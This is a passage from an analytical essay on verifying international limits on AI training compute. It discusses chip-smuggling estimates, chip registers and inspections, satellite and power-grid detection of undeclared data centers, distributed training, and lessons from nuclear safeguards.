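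At the Chinese end, Epoch multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each one handles. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Their yearly volumes are much less certain, and Epoch's range for a typical seller is about 200 to 12,000 chips. Epoch then added an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers and estimated a total of about 700,000 chips.

The published estimate is a weighted average of the two estimates, and its range is narrower than either one's, probably too narrow. Averaging cancels only the errors that the estimates do not share, and these two rely on some of the same press reports. An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, close to Epoch's 169,000. But Epoch modeled the Chinese market on that earlier work, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

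Customs records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nuclear inspectors compare shipments and receipts in the same way. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips. Epoch also estimates from customs and production data that about 10% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China. Adding the central estimate of 660,000 chips to the 1.12 million that Chinese customers acquired legally gives about 9%, which suggests that the estimate is at least roughly right.

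Identifying the final buyers is much harder. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips over about seven months.

### What a register would have to record

Chip accounting would replace these estimates with a list. For each data center, the sum is the same as for a store of reactor fuel:

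chips that should be there = first inventory + chips received − chips passed on − chips scrapped

Like fuel assemblies, chips are whole objects that inspectors can count without measurement error. Any discrepancy comes from bad paperwork, theft or a lie, and each chip's serial number helps an inspector find out which.

Production is the easiest term to check. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the world's most advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. Inspectors at a few factories could record nearly every new chip before it was sold, much as the IAEA once counted centrifuge rotors in Iran. Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that production may be less concentrated by the time some of the on-chip devices that could help verify a treaty are in wide use, because those devices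 would take years to develop and another four years to spread.

Sales are harder to follow. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe how Nvidia's chips pass through server builders, a few large distributors and many small resellers around the world. They consider it impractical to follow the paperwork for every chip and suggest tracing a random sample from the manufacturer to the final building, although a smuggler can still forge documents.

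The United States does not yet have a register of this kind. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export rules, receives license applications and export filings. These show how many chips exporters have sent a customer over the years, not how many the customer has today. Only one class of approved foreign data centers must keep inventory logs and report on them twice a year.

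False reports of scrapped chips could become a large loophole. One American supercomputing center had to replace about 0.45% of its 1,056 Nvidia chips each year, according to a study that Avellar and Grunewald cite. At that rate, about 90,000 out of 20 million chips would fail every year. An owner could hide 1,000 working chips by reporting them as broken, and they would make up only about 1% of the world's reported failures. To close the loophole, owners could hand in their broken chips for inspection, much as the IAEA checked broken centrifuges in Iran.

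### Serial numbers and dummy servers

Avellar and Grunewald set out how an inspection could work. They wrote for American export officials, but the steps would suit a treaty too:

1. Before the visit, the company sends in its export license, a list of serial numbers, a map of the server racks, its shipping and receiving records, and the names of the staff who will guide the inspectors.
2. On site, the inspectors compare the number of chips with the register.
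3. They pick a random sample and read the serial numbers themselves.
4. They photograph the equipment, with the time and place recorded, and write a report listing any discrepancy.

Inspectors can use a fairly small sample if many chips are missing. If 1% of the declared chips in a large data center are gone, checking 229 at random gives inspectors a 90% chance of finding at least one missing.

But a serial number on a sticker is weak evidence. According to the Super Micro indictment, the smugglers filled a facility with non-working dummy servers and labeled them with the serial numbers of machines already sent to China. One of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check their guides' identities, look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment runs. A stronger test uses the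 secret cryptographic key inside each modern AI chip. An inspector sends a switched-on chip a challenge that can be answered only with that key, so a dummy would fail.

Visits take time and staff, and the Bureau is short of both. A less demanding option is to choose serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to the nearest American embassy or trade office. Data centers already replace failed chips, so going without a few more for some days should not disrupt them much. A smuggler might fly one chip back before the deadline, but would struggle to do so for every request.

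Another idea for locating chips is to measure how long each one takes to respond to a message from a server at a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 km away. A slow response is much weaker evidence of location, because the owner can delay it. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers, which is very little for an industry of this size. Nvidia is developing such a system. The method can't track chips in transit or in a warehouse, and someone who took control of the servers could fake the timings.

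Avellar and Grunewald rate site visits, return requests and timing checks as highly effective. That seems fair for site visits, which export officials already make, but return requests and timing checks have not yet been tested against a determined smuggler. All three also rely on a list of known chips, so nobody can demand the return of a chip whose number was never registered.

### How many missing chips would matter

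The answer depends on the compute threshold. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second on paper, going by the rating in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*. Real training runs get less out of it, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is a reasonable assumption. The time a cluster needs is then

days = total operations ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400)

The draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The largest training run of publicly known size used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI.

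| Size of training run | Chips | Time needed | Share of 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 1,000 | 29 days | 0.005% |
| 10²⁵ operations | 10,000 | 29 days | 0.05% |
| 10²⁷ operations | 100,000 | 290 days | 0.5% |

Under the highest limit, a register could be missing several thousand chips without much danger, but under the lowest it would have to be accurate to within one chip in 20,000. Even that accuracy would be enough only if the violator were in a hurry, because 100 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations if given ten times as long.

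Random checks also become much harder at the lower limit. If someone has taken 100,000 chips from a registered stock of 20.2 million, inspectors need to test only about 460 chips, chosen at random worldwide, for a 90% chance of finding one missing. For the same chance when only 1,000 have been taken, inspectors need to test about 46,500. That is a lot of work but not absurd, and they could reduce it by focusing on owners they have reason to doubt.

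Today's estimates are far too inaccurate for either limit. By Epoch's central estimate, enough chips have been smuggled to fill six clusters of 100,000 H100s, or 660 clusters of 1,000. Counting Oracle's chips twice caused an even larger error. Existing law does not offer a better basis. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models are trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but Ansari points out that companies report the figure themselves and that regulators have no independent way to check it.

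The margin for error is also shrinking, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Suppose the computation needed for some dangerous ability falls to a third each year. After three years, a run that once took 100,000 chips would take about 3,700. If the world's stock of chips meanwhile grew 2.5-fold a year, the share needed for the run would fall from 0.5% to about 0.001%. The factor of three is only an illustration, but some such decline is very likely. The IAEA has been able to keep its significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kg since 1977, but a chip register would have to meet a stricter standard every few years while counting many more chips.

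### The first inventory

Millions of chips would already be in use when any agreement began. Each government would declare its own, and any chips it omitted from that first declaration would also be missing from all later accounting, like the plutonium that North Korea did not declare in 1992.

Inspectors would have a better starting point than they had in North Korea, where the state being inspected held most of the evidence. Most AI chips come from companies outside the country where they end up, and those companies have production and sales records. If the manufacturers' records showed 1.5 million chips going to a country and it declared 1.3 million, inspectors would know to ask about the other 200,000. Chips smuggled out of Malaysia or Singapore would also show up as a shortage there, though the records would not show where they had gone.

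The count is weakest for chips that a country makes for itself. Epoch estimates that Huawei had made about 1.25 million AI chips by the end of 2025, but warns against taking its error margins for them too literally. Inspectors would depend on China's own factory records to count these chips. Huawei's output is still modest, since Epoch expects it to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

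Chips missing from a register matter less over time, unlike missing plutonium, which remains usable in weapons for thousands of years. AI chips are usually retired after several years, and newer models soon outnumber them. If a first inventory at the end of 2025 had missed 1 million H100-equivalents, it would have missed 5% of the world's stock. After three more years of growth at the recent pace, those chips would make up about 0.3%.

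That comparison somewhat understates the risk from hidden chips, because a million H100s can perform 10²⁷ operations in 29 days however many newer chips exist elsewhere. Companies often retire working chips because newer ones do the same work at lower cost, but a government running a secret project may not mind the electricity bill. The low failure rate at the supercomputing center suggests that hidden chips could remain useful for longer than their commercial life, although the center's chips were still fairly new. The effect of a mistake in the first inventory would probably fade within a decade or so, but it would matter most in the first few years of an agreement.

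## Finding undeclared AI data centers

A register can't list chips that nobody reported, so inspectors would also need a way to find data centers that a state had not declared. Foreign governments found Fordow before any centrifuges were installed there. A large AI data center should be easier to find, because it uses far more electricity than a centrifuge plant and turns nearly all of it into heat. Smaller data centers have less of this advantage, and researchers disagree mainly about how large a site must be for outsiders to detect it.

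### What a large site looks like from above

Epoch AI looks for three features in satellite pictures which, taken together, distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

- cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, usually rectangular units with fans on top
- backup generators, usually diesel, in neat rows beside the building
- a substation, where power arrives from the grid (in China it is often inside a building of its own, with cables coming out)

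Construction is easier to follow than operation. Workers clear land, lay foundations and put up steel over many months, and free low-resolution satellite images are often enough to show this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the builder's announcements. In April 2025 the builder said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed that the foundations were not finished.

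Permits add details that pictures lack. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data center normally needs an air quality permit, which gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Pictures can also show when a company exceeds its permit. In spring 2025, aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had permission for only 15. It later removed the extra ones.

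In both cases the location was already public. A government building a secret data center would not announce it or publish its permits, so anyone looking for it would have to rely mostly on the pictures.

### How Epoch AI builds its catalog

Epoch usually starts its search from a company announcement, a news story or a post on social media. After the New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, Epoch searched satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and found large buildings that matched those at an Amazon site it already knew in Indiana. Sometimes it finds sites by accident. While looking for one of Meta's data centers in Ohio, it came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

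It then estimates the site's capacity from the cooling equipment:

IT power = cooling capacity of one unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity servers and network equipment can draw, not counting cooling. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts (MW) of heat. The water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 MW.

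Dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* uses this method to estimate 82 MW and 88,000 H100-equivalents for a site in Virginia. Epoch could tell that one building there was already running because its spinning fans had left colored smears in the image.

Epoch thinks that about 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but it has made larger mistakes. It once put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because it mistook air-cooled equipment for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data center is a more serious problem for a search. It has no obvious cooling fans outside, though Amazon wasn't trying to hide anything, and it can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips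 produce more heat in less space.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the catalog in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. The 15% figure that Koopmanschap and Barten quote comes from that launch. By late November 2026 the catalog covered 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, and on December 3 Epoch AI estimated the catalog's share of the world's AI computing capacity at 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

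The other half is not necessarily hidden or even hard to find, because Epoch concentrates on the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024. It also says it may be missing many sites below 100 MW. The average site in the catalog has about 157 MW of IT power, roughly 16 times as much as the smallest sites that researchers hope to detect. The catalog is therefore good evidence that a small team can find very large data centers whose owners talk about them, but much weaker evidence that it could find a site whose owner wants to keep it secret.

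### A small test of automatic recognition

Nobody can check every building in a country by eye. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program that distinguishes data centers from other buildings in satellite pictures. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program recognized every data center above 10 MW in the test but missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

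Four sites are too few to support much of a conclusion. A program that normally recognized half of such small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The test also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. The perfect score on large sites means little because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many the test included. If there were ten, the program could still be missing about a quarter of such sites in general, and if there were fifty, about 6%.

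They also give no false-alarm rate, which matters a great deal in a search. If inspectors ran the program on a million buildings and it wrongly flagged 1% of them, they would have 10,000 false alarms to check. At 0.1% they would have 1,000, which is still a lot, but they could probably manage that by looking more closely at the pictures.

The test also used only sites that somebody already knew about. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite pictures poorly suited to finding data centers "from scratch", even very large ones, because the buildings may look too generic. It describes automatic detection as mostly conceptual so far. Clymer's program suggests that this is slightly too pessimistic, but recognizing a data center in a picture is much easier than searching a whole country for one.

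### From 100,000 chips down to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten go through the problem by size, assuming that each H100-equivalent needs about one kilowatt (kW).

| H100-equivalents | Power | Outward signs | If nobody hides it | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant and power supply | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant on a fairly small building | Mostly detectable | Inspectors can't rule it out |
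| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Nothing distinctive to see | Nothing distinctive to see |

The chips in a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents fit into about 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field. The building is therefore not especially big, but it has an unusual amount of cooling for its size. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with only 3% of the rest. That 3% is still more than 150,000 buildings, so an analyst would have to look at the size and arrangement of the towers as well as their presence. Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also expect sites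 above 10,000 H100-equivalents to have recognizable features, including substations.

The amount of electricity a site uses does not show that it is an AI data center either. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low. The United States also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of 75 MW, and many smelters, paper mills and chemical plants that run day and night. An inspector could work through a list of that length, but it would take time.

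A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents doesn't need cooling towers, and its equipment looks like that of many hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, and millions of other businesses where such a load would not stand out. A small site also employs fewer people, so it is less likely that one of them will reveal it.

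Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites "reliably" detect sites above 10 MW. That seems too strong, given the limited testing and Amazon's buildings without visible fans. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure depends on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and they are unsure how well deliberate concealment would work. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more cautious. They think searching for secret data centers may be effective above 50,000 chips, but doubt it could be the "load-bearing" part of an agreement, because a state could hide smaller sites too easily.

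Better sensors may help. A satellite launched in March 2026 can map heat at a resolution of 3.5 meters, which the Federation of American Scientists expects to be fine enough to show useful features of data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that satellite and infrared images would work best when combined with inspections of suspect sites. It also proposes checking the design of declared data centers, as the IAEA does for declared nuclear plants, so that they can't contain computing space that inspectors don't know about.

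### The electricity behind a bomb and behind a training run

The clearest difference between searching for data centers and searching for enrichment plants is in electricity use. Engineers measure the effort of separating uranium-235 from uranium-238 in separative work units. One significant quantity of highly enriched uranium is about 28 kg at 90% enrichment. By the standard formula, producing it from natural uranium, with 0.3% uranium-235 left in the waste, takes about 193 units per kilogram, or 5,400 units in all.

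A modern centrifuge plant uses roughly 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity per unit, and 100 is a reasonable allowance for a less efficient one. A year has 8,760 hours, so making one significant quantity a year takes an average of

5,400 × 50 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 31 kW, or 5,400 × 100 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 62 kW

That is less than many supermarkets use. Ventilation and other services would add something, but not enough to make the plant conspicuous.

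*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) bases its estimate of chip power on an Nvidia server with eight H100s, rated at 10.2 kW. Servers usually run below their rating, so each chip and its share of the server draw about 1 kW, or about 1.6 kW with cooling. The centrifuge plant therefore uses as much power as 19 to 39 H100s.

A site with 10,000 H100s would draw about 10 MW for its servers alone, at least 160 times as much as the centrifuges. Epoch AI's estimates for the four largest real sites in its catalog, ranked by IT power, are similar, at 0.8 to 1.3 kW per H100-equivalent before cooling. The lower figures are for sites with mostly newer chips. If future chips halved the power needed for each H100-equivalent, a search that could find any site above 10 MW would miss sites with up to 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

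Older enrichment methods were harder to hide. Gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, uses about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit. At that rate, enriching the same bomb's worth of uranium would take an average of about 1.5 MW, but diffusion plants were far larger and drew hundreds of megawatts or more. Iraq's electromagnetic method needed even more power for the same output. The plant at Tarmiya had 132 MW of transformers for a planned output of about half a significant quantity a year.

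The visibility of a secret program therefore depends on the process it uses. Centrifuges made enrichment much harder to detect from its power use, and more efficient chips or training methods could do the same for AI development. American analysts also misjudged what the plant at Tarmiya was for, which is a reason not to rely on electricity use alone.

The comparison also depends on the compute threshold. The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would require states to register any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. By Parshall's figures, a cluster of 16 H100s draws about 26 kW with cooling, slightly less than the centrifuge plant. At that threshold, an undeclared AI cluster would be no easier for outsiders to find than an undeclared enrichment plant.

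### What a power company could notice

Parshall is more optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten about finding small sites, at least where inspectors can trust electricity grid data. A cluster of 16 H100s uses about 20 times as much power as an average American household, which practically rules out hiding one in an ordinary home. Among businesses, the cluster stands out because a training run draws power steadily around the clock, while most businesses use much less at night.

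In Parshall's sample of 796 buildings with an average load above 50 kW, only 6 had a load anywhere near as flat as that. The United States has about 492,000 buildings of this size, according to a government model of the country's building stock. If the sample were typical, about 3,700 of them would look suspicious, whereas the model itself implies that only 7 or 8 would. Parshall used a convenience sample, so the true number could easily be between the two, but inspectors could visit even 3,700 buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a steady load of 100 kW unremarkable because many businesses need refrigeration or work at night, but Parshall's data suggest that few of those loads are really flat.

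Inspectors could also look for missing power, much as they look for missing plutonium:

unexplained power = power leaving the substation − power recorded by customers' meters − losses in the lines

Parshall tried a version of this on measurements from the California Institute of Technology campus. Ordinary fluctuations left an error of about 4 to 5 kW, so a cluster of 16 chips switching on would stand out clearly. A steady load is harder to find this way than a sudden jump, because the power company would need to know its losses quite accurately. A typical line from a substation to a neighborhood carries about 6 MW, and if 2% of that escapes as heat, the loss is 120 kW, more than four such clusters would use.

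Power companies have found hidden operations by their electricity use. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year at about 4,000 sites, an average of 24 kW each. The provincial utility located them by comparing meter readings along its lines, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. In California, Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers whose average load was above 3.8 kW.

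These utilities were looking for people hiding from the government, but an international inspector might be looking for a data center that the government is hiding. The power company's records would then come from the state under suspicion. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out that electricity data are generally less sensitive than other intelligence, so states may be more willing to share them. That helps only if inspectors can check the data, for instance with their own meters. Parshall's method is promising for catching a company that breaks the rules in a country that wants to enforce them, but it would be much weaker against an uncooperative state.

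### Training across many sites

All these limits apply to a single site, but a developer can split training across several. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 were trained across multiple data centers, mainly because it is hard to get enough power in one location. Those were large sites run by well-known companies, so splitting the training did little to hide them.

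Undeclared data centers are harder to find when each site is small. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw at least 100 MW and would be hard to miss. Twenty sites of 5,000 chips would have the same total capacity, but at one kilowatt per chip, each would need only about 5 MW, which is below the level at which satellites have been shown to work. A search for large data centers could miss all of them, even though together they would be well above any limit in the draft agreements.

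The sites have to keep exchanging updates to the model, which is difficult for the developer because ordinary internet connections are thousands of times slower than the links inside a data center. Newer methods exchange updates less often and compress them heavily, which makes training somewhat less efficient. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ operations. That is about a thousandth of the largest training run of publicly known size, and less than half the strictest proposed limit. Rahman's simulations suggest that the approach could go well beyond that limit, but they extrapolate from small experiments, and the efficiency losses at the largest scale are very uncertain. It would be unwise to design an agreement that assumes the approach won't work.

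Spreading a run across many sites also gives inspectors more chances to find one. If they had an independent 10% chance of finding each of twenty sites, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. Finding one might be enough, since an unregistered cluster above the limit would break the agreement whatever it was computing.

Parshall estimates how many random inspections it would take to find an illicit cluster in the United States. In the harder cases, where a cluster doesn't stand out in the grid data, inspectors couldn't rule out about 235,000 places. If 131 of them held illicit clusters, about 2,650 inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one within two years. If only 13 did, inspectors would need about 24,000 inspections a year for the same chance. American workplace safety officials make about 30,000 visits a year, so neither number is impossible for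 a national regulator. Both estimates assume that an inspector who visits the right place always finds the chips.

Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA needs a specific question before it can visit a place that a state has not declared, and no government has agreed to thousands of random visits a year. Foreign inspectors looking for undeclared data centers would therefore probably depend more on tips from workers. Every extra site needs electricians, technicians and people to replace broken parts, and Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs could work even when a developer has divided its chips among fairly small clusters.

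## Which nuclear lessons apply to AI chips

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published one of the fullest plans for an agreement on AI chips. They think that AI far smarter than people could lead to human extinction. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains a complete treaty text and notes on the older treaties behind each article. Many of those treaties are nuclear, so the draft gives a detailed idea of what copying the nuclear system would involve.

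### A treaty draft and its models

The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in nearly every other country. Members would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data center, and smaller runs would not need approval. Any connected group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored site. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues chose 16 partly because a cluster of that size takes about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many.

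| Part of the draft | Nuclear model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the size of training runs | The significant quantity; the 150-kiloton cap on underground tests in a 1974 treaty | The head of the technical body can change the limits at once, for 30 days |
| All larger clusters in declared sites within 120 days | Declared plants under safeguards | Some owners may have to move their chips |
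| A register of chips, updated every 90 days | The first inventory and later reports of changes | Serial numbers identify each item |
| Tracking of new chips from the factory | The count of rotors in Iran; the watch on missile factories under a 1987 treaty | Production stops wherever inspectors can't follow it |
| Broken chips count as working until their supervised destruction | Checks on failed centrifuges in Iran | Very little |
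| Cameras, sensors and inspectors in data centers | IAEA cameras and seals | Inspectors must also learn what the chips are computing |
| Challenge inspections within 24 hours | Special inspections and complementary access | The United States and China must both agree to each one |

The 1987 treaty banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Uppsala University (2026) describes how American inspectors watched every truck that left a Soviet missile plant, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Watching the gate would work less well for chips, because a worker could carry several out in a bag. Inspectors would therefore have to follow production inside the factories, most of which are in Taiwan. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, and the draft suggests a similar arrangement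 for chips.

The draft probably falls furthest short of the agreements it is modeled on in its rules for challenge inspections. It takes the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, with no right of refusal. No member has ever used this power (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). Under the draft, a government that suspected a hidden site could request an inspection, but the agreement's Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus. The council's first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory, a veto Iran did not have under the 2015 nuclear deal.

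A country that blocked an inspection would risk retaliation, since the draft lets members respond to credible evidence of a violation with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force. A disputed tip could therefore lead to an airstrike. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, which is enough to follow up good tips but far fewer than the thousands that Parshall estimates random searches would take. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. They also concede that a precedent shows only that states have accepted something similar before, not that it would work for AI.

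### Undeclared work in declared data centers

Chips at a declared site can still do forbidden work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, divides the search for undeclared computing into two tasks. Inspectors must account for everything known data centers do and make sure there are no hidden data centers or large, scattered collections of chips. Inspectors faced both problems in Iraq, which had a hidden plant at Tarmiya and secretly used an inspected reactor.

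Counting chips would not expose that kind of misuse, so inspectors would need a second sum:

unexplained computation = all the work the chips did − the declared work

Inspectors could estimate the chips' total computation from power meters and other sensors, and check the declared work by rerunning samples of it on computers they trust.

Counting chips is easy, but measuring their use is much harder, and the arithmetic looks similar to that of a reprocessing plant. A data center with 100,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ useful operations a year. If inspectors can account for its work to within 1%, about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations could go unexplained, which is 13 times the draft's limit for a single training run. To rule out one forbidden run a year, they would have to account for the work to within 0.08%, a stricter standard than the IAEA's 0.2% for an enrichment plant.

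Inspectors could avoid some of this accounting if an agreement required slow network cables at sites that only run models, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Under the draft, owners would also have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent kinds of check. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors such as power meters. These need much more research before they could withstand a determined government. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could start using these fairly soon, but nobody knows how well they would work.

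### Krawec's 24 tools

A more modest approach is to borrow individual tools instead of the whole system. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) lists 24 tools the IAEA uses to evaluate a country, looks for an AI counterpart to each, and discusses three in detail.

Krawec rates a database of public information as highly feasible. The IAEA's version gathers news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts correct the entries for their assigned countries. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission. Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating because AI companies already publish some information about their models' abilities and risks and might agree to publish more. Krawec gives a full list of the hardware in each data center a low rating because no international body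 has the power to demand it.

These ratings describe how easily someone could start using a tool, and the easiest tools to start using would mostly reveal the least. A company that chooses what to report can leave out whatever would embarrass it, and a database of public information can't include a project that nobody has mentioned. The IAEA also built its system in the opposite order to these ratings. Compulsory inventories came in the 1970s and voluntary trade reports in 1993, when inspectors already had something to compare the reports with. An AI database could be compared only with outside estimates such as Epoch AI's. It would still be worth building, because it would be cheap and its entries would help check a register if states ever agreed on one.

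### Whether to look first for chips, sites or people

Inspectors with a limited budget would have to choose whether to start with chips or buildings. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips, partly because a government could train a model across several small hidden sites, and partly because most data centers do little or no AI work. They cite a 2024 estimate that AI used less than a fifth of the data center industry's electricity. Inspectors who started with buildings would therefore spend much of their time in the wrong ones, some of them full of classified government computers. The chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 factories.

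Koopmanschap and Barten seem to disagree. They divide verification into preventing the misuse of monitored chips, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden capacity. They conclude that finding hidden capacity determines whether verification succeeds, because without it inspectors see only the computing power that governments choose to show them. It also gets the least attention in the eight proposals they review. Of the 34 kinds of measure they list from those proposals, 15 deal with misuse, 11 with new chips and 8 with hidden capacity.

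These are mostly answers to different questions. Scher and Thiergart ask what inspectors should track, and Koopmanschap and Barten ask where a system would fail first. Both pairs think that small hidden sites are very hard to find. Scher and Thiergart see that as a reason to keep chips from reaching such sites. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that if inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden sites only when a country joined. They don't recommend concentrating research on the search, because progress there may be harder than on the other problems.

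Governments have no fallback for hidden capacity, because they can't shut down a site they don't know about. By contrast, if they can't track new chips, they can halt production at a handful of factories, and if they can't monitor a known data center, they can cut its power.

People disagree about whether monitoring should cover chips that already exist. Some would watch only the factories, arguing that new chips will soon far outnumber the old ones. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They are right for as long as the old chips keep working. They would have national authorities search sales records, interview the technicians who build data centers and require owners to report their chips.

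*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, where they could read code, internal messages, work logs and records of chip use. The plan needs no new technology. It would also cover research, which chip counts and searches for buildings mostly miss. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had developed about half of them with less than 8 H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

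A government could still move its researchers to a secret site, much as Iraq set up its centrifuge group at Rashdiya. To rule that out, Choussat and Khoja rely on manufacturers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data, so their plan also needs chip tracking.

Chips seem the best place to start, mainly because delay does more harm there. Inspectors will later have to find every chip sold before monitoring of the factories begins.

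### Testing the comparison

| | Nuclear material | AI chips | Does the lesson carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Declared accounts can balance while a secret plant runs | A register can be accurate while a secret data center runs | Yes |
| First inventory | The inspected state holds most of the evidence | Foreign manufacturers hold much of it | Yes, and the job is easier |
| Outside intelligence | It found Natanz and Fordow | Inspectors would need it for smaller sites | Yes |
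| Access on suspicion | A day's notice is too short to clean out a plant | A day is enough to empty a small site | Only for large sites |
| Unbroken monitoring | A gap can ruin a count | A gap can hide a whole training run | Yes, with less time to spare |
| Source | Uranium, found in many countries | A few chip factories | No, and inspectors benefit |
| Traces | Particles remain for years | Little remains once the servers are gone | No |
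| Dangerous amount | 8 kg of plutonium since 1977 | Falls as methods improve | No |
| Place of use | Where the material is | The user may be on another continent | No, but inspectors can adapt |
| After discovery | Inspectors can remove the material | Nobody can recall a copied model | No |

The nuclear lesson that most safely applies to AI chips is the need to check that declarations are complete. Baker collects experts' explanations for why the negotiators of the early safeguards agreements did not design them to find secret plants. The negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report such plants. They also thought that few countries could master the whole route from ore to bomb material, and that governments would never accept inspectors with wider access. Some of these assumptions were true at the time but did not stay true. Negotiators of a chip agreement could easily make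 similar ones, for instance that satellites will find any data center that matters, or that no government can make good chips in secret.

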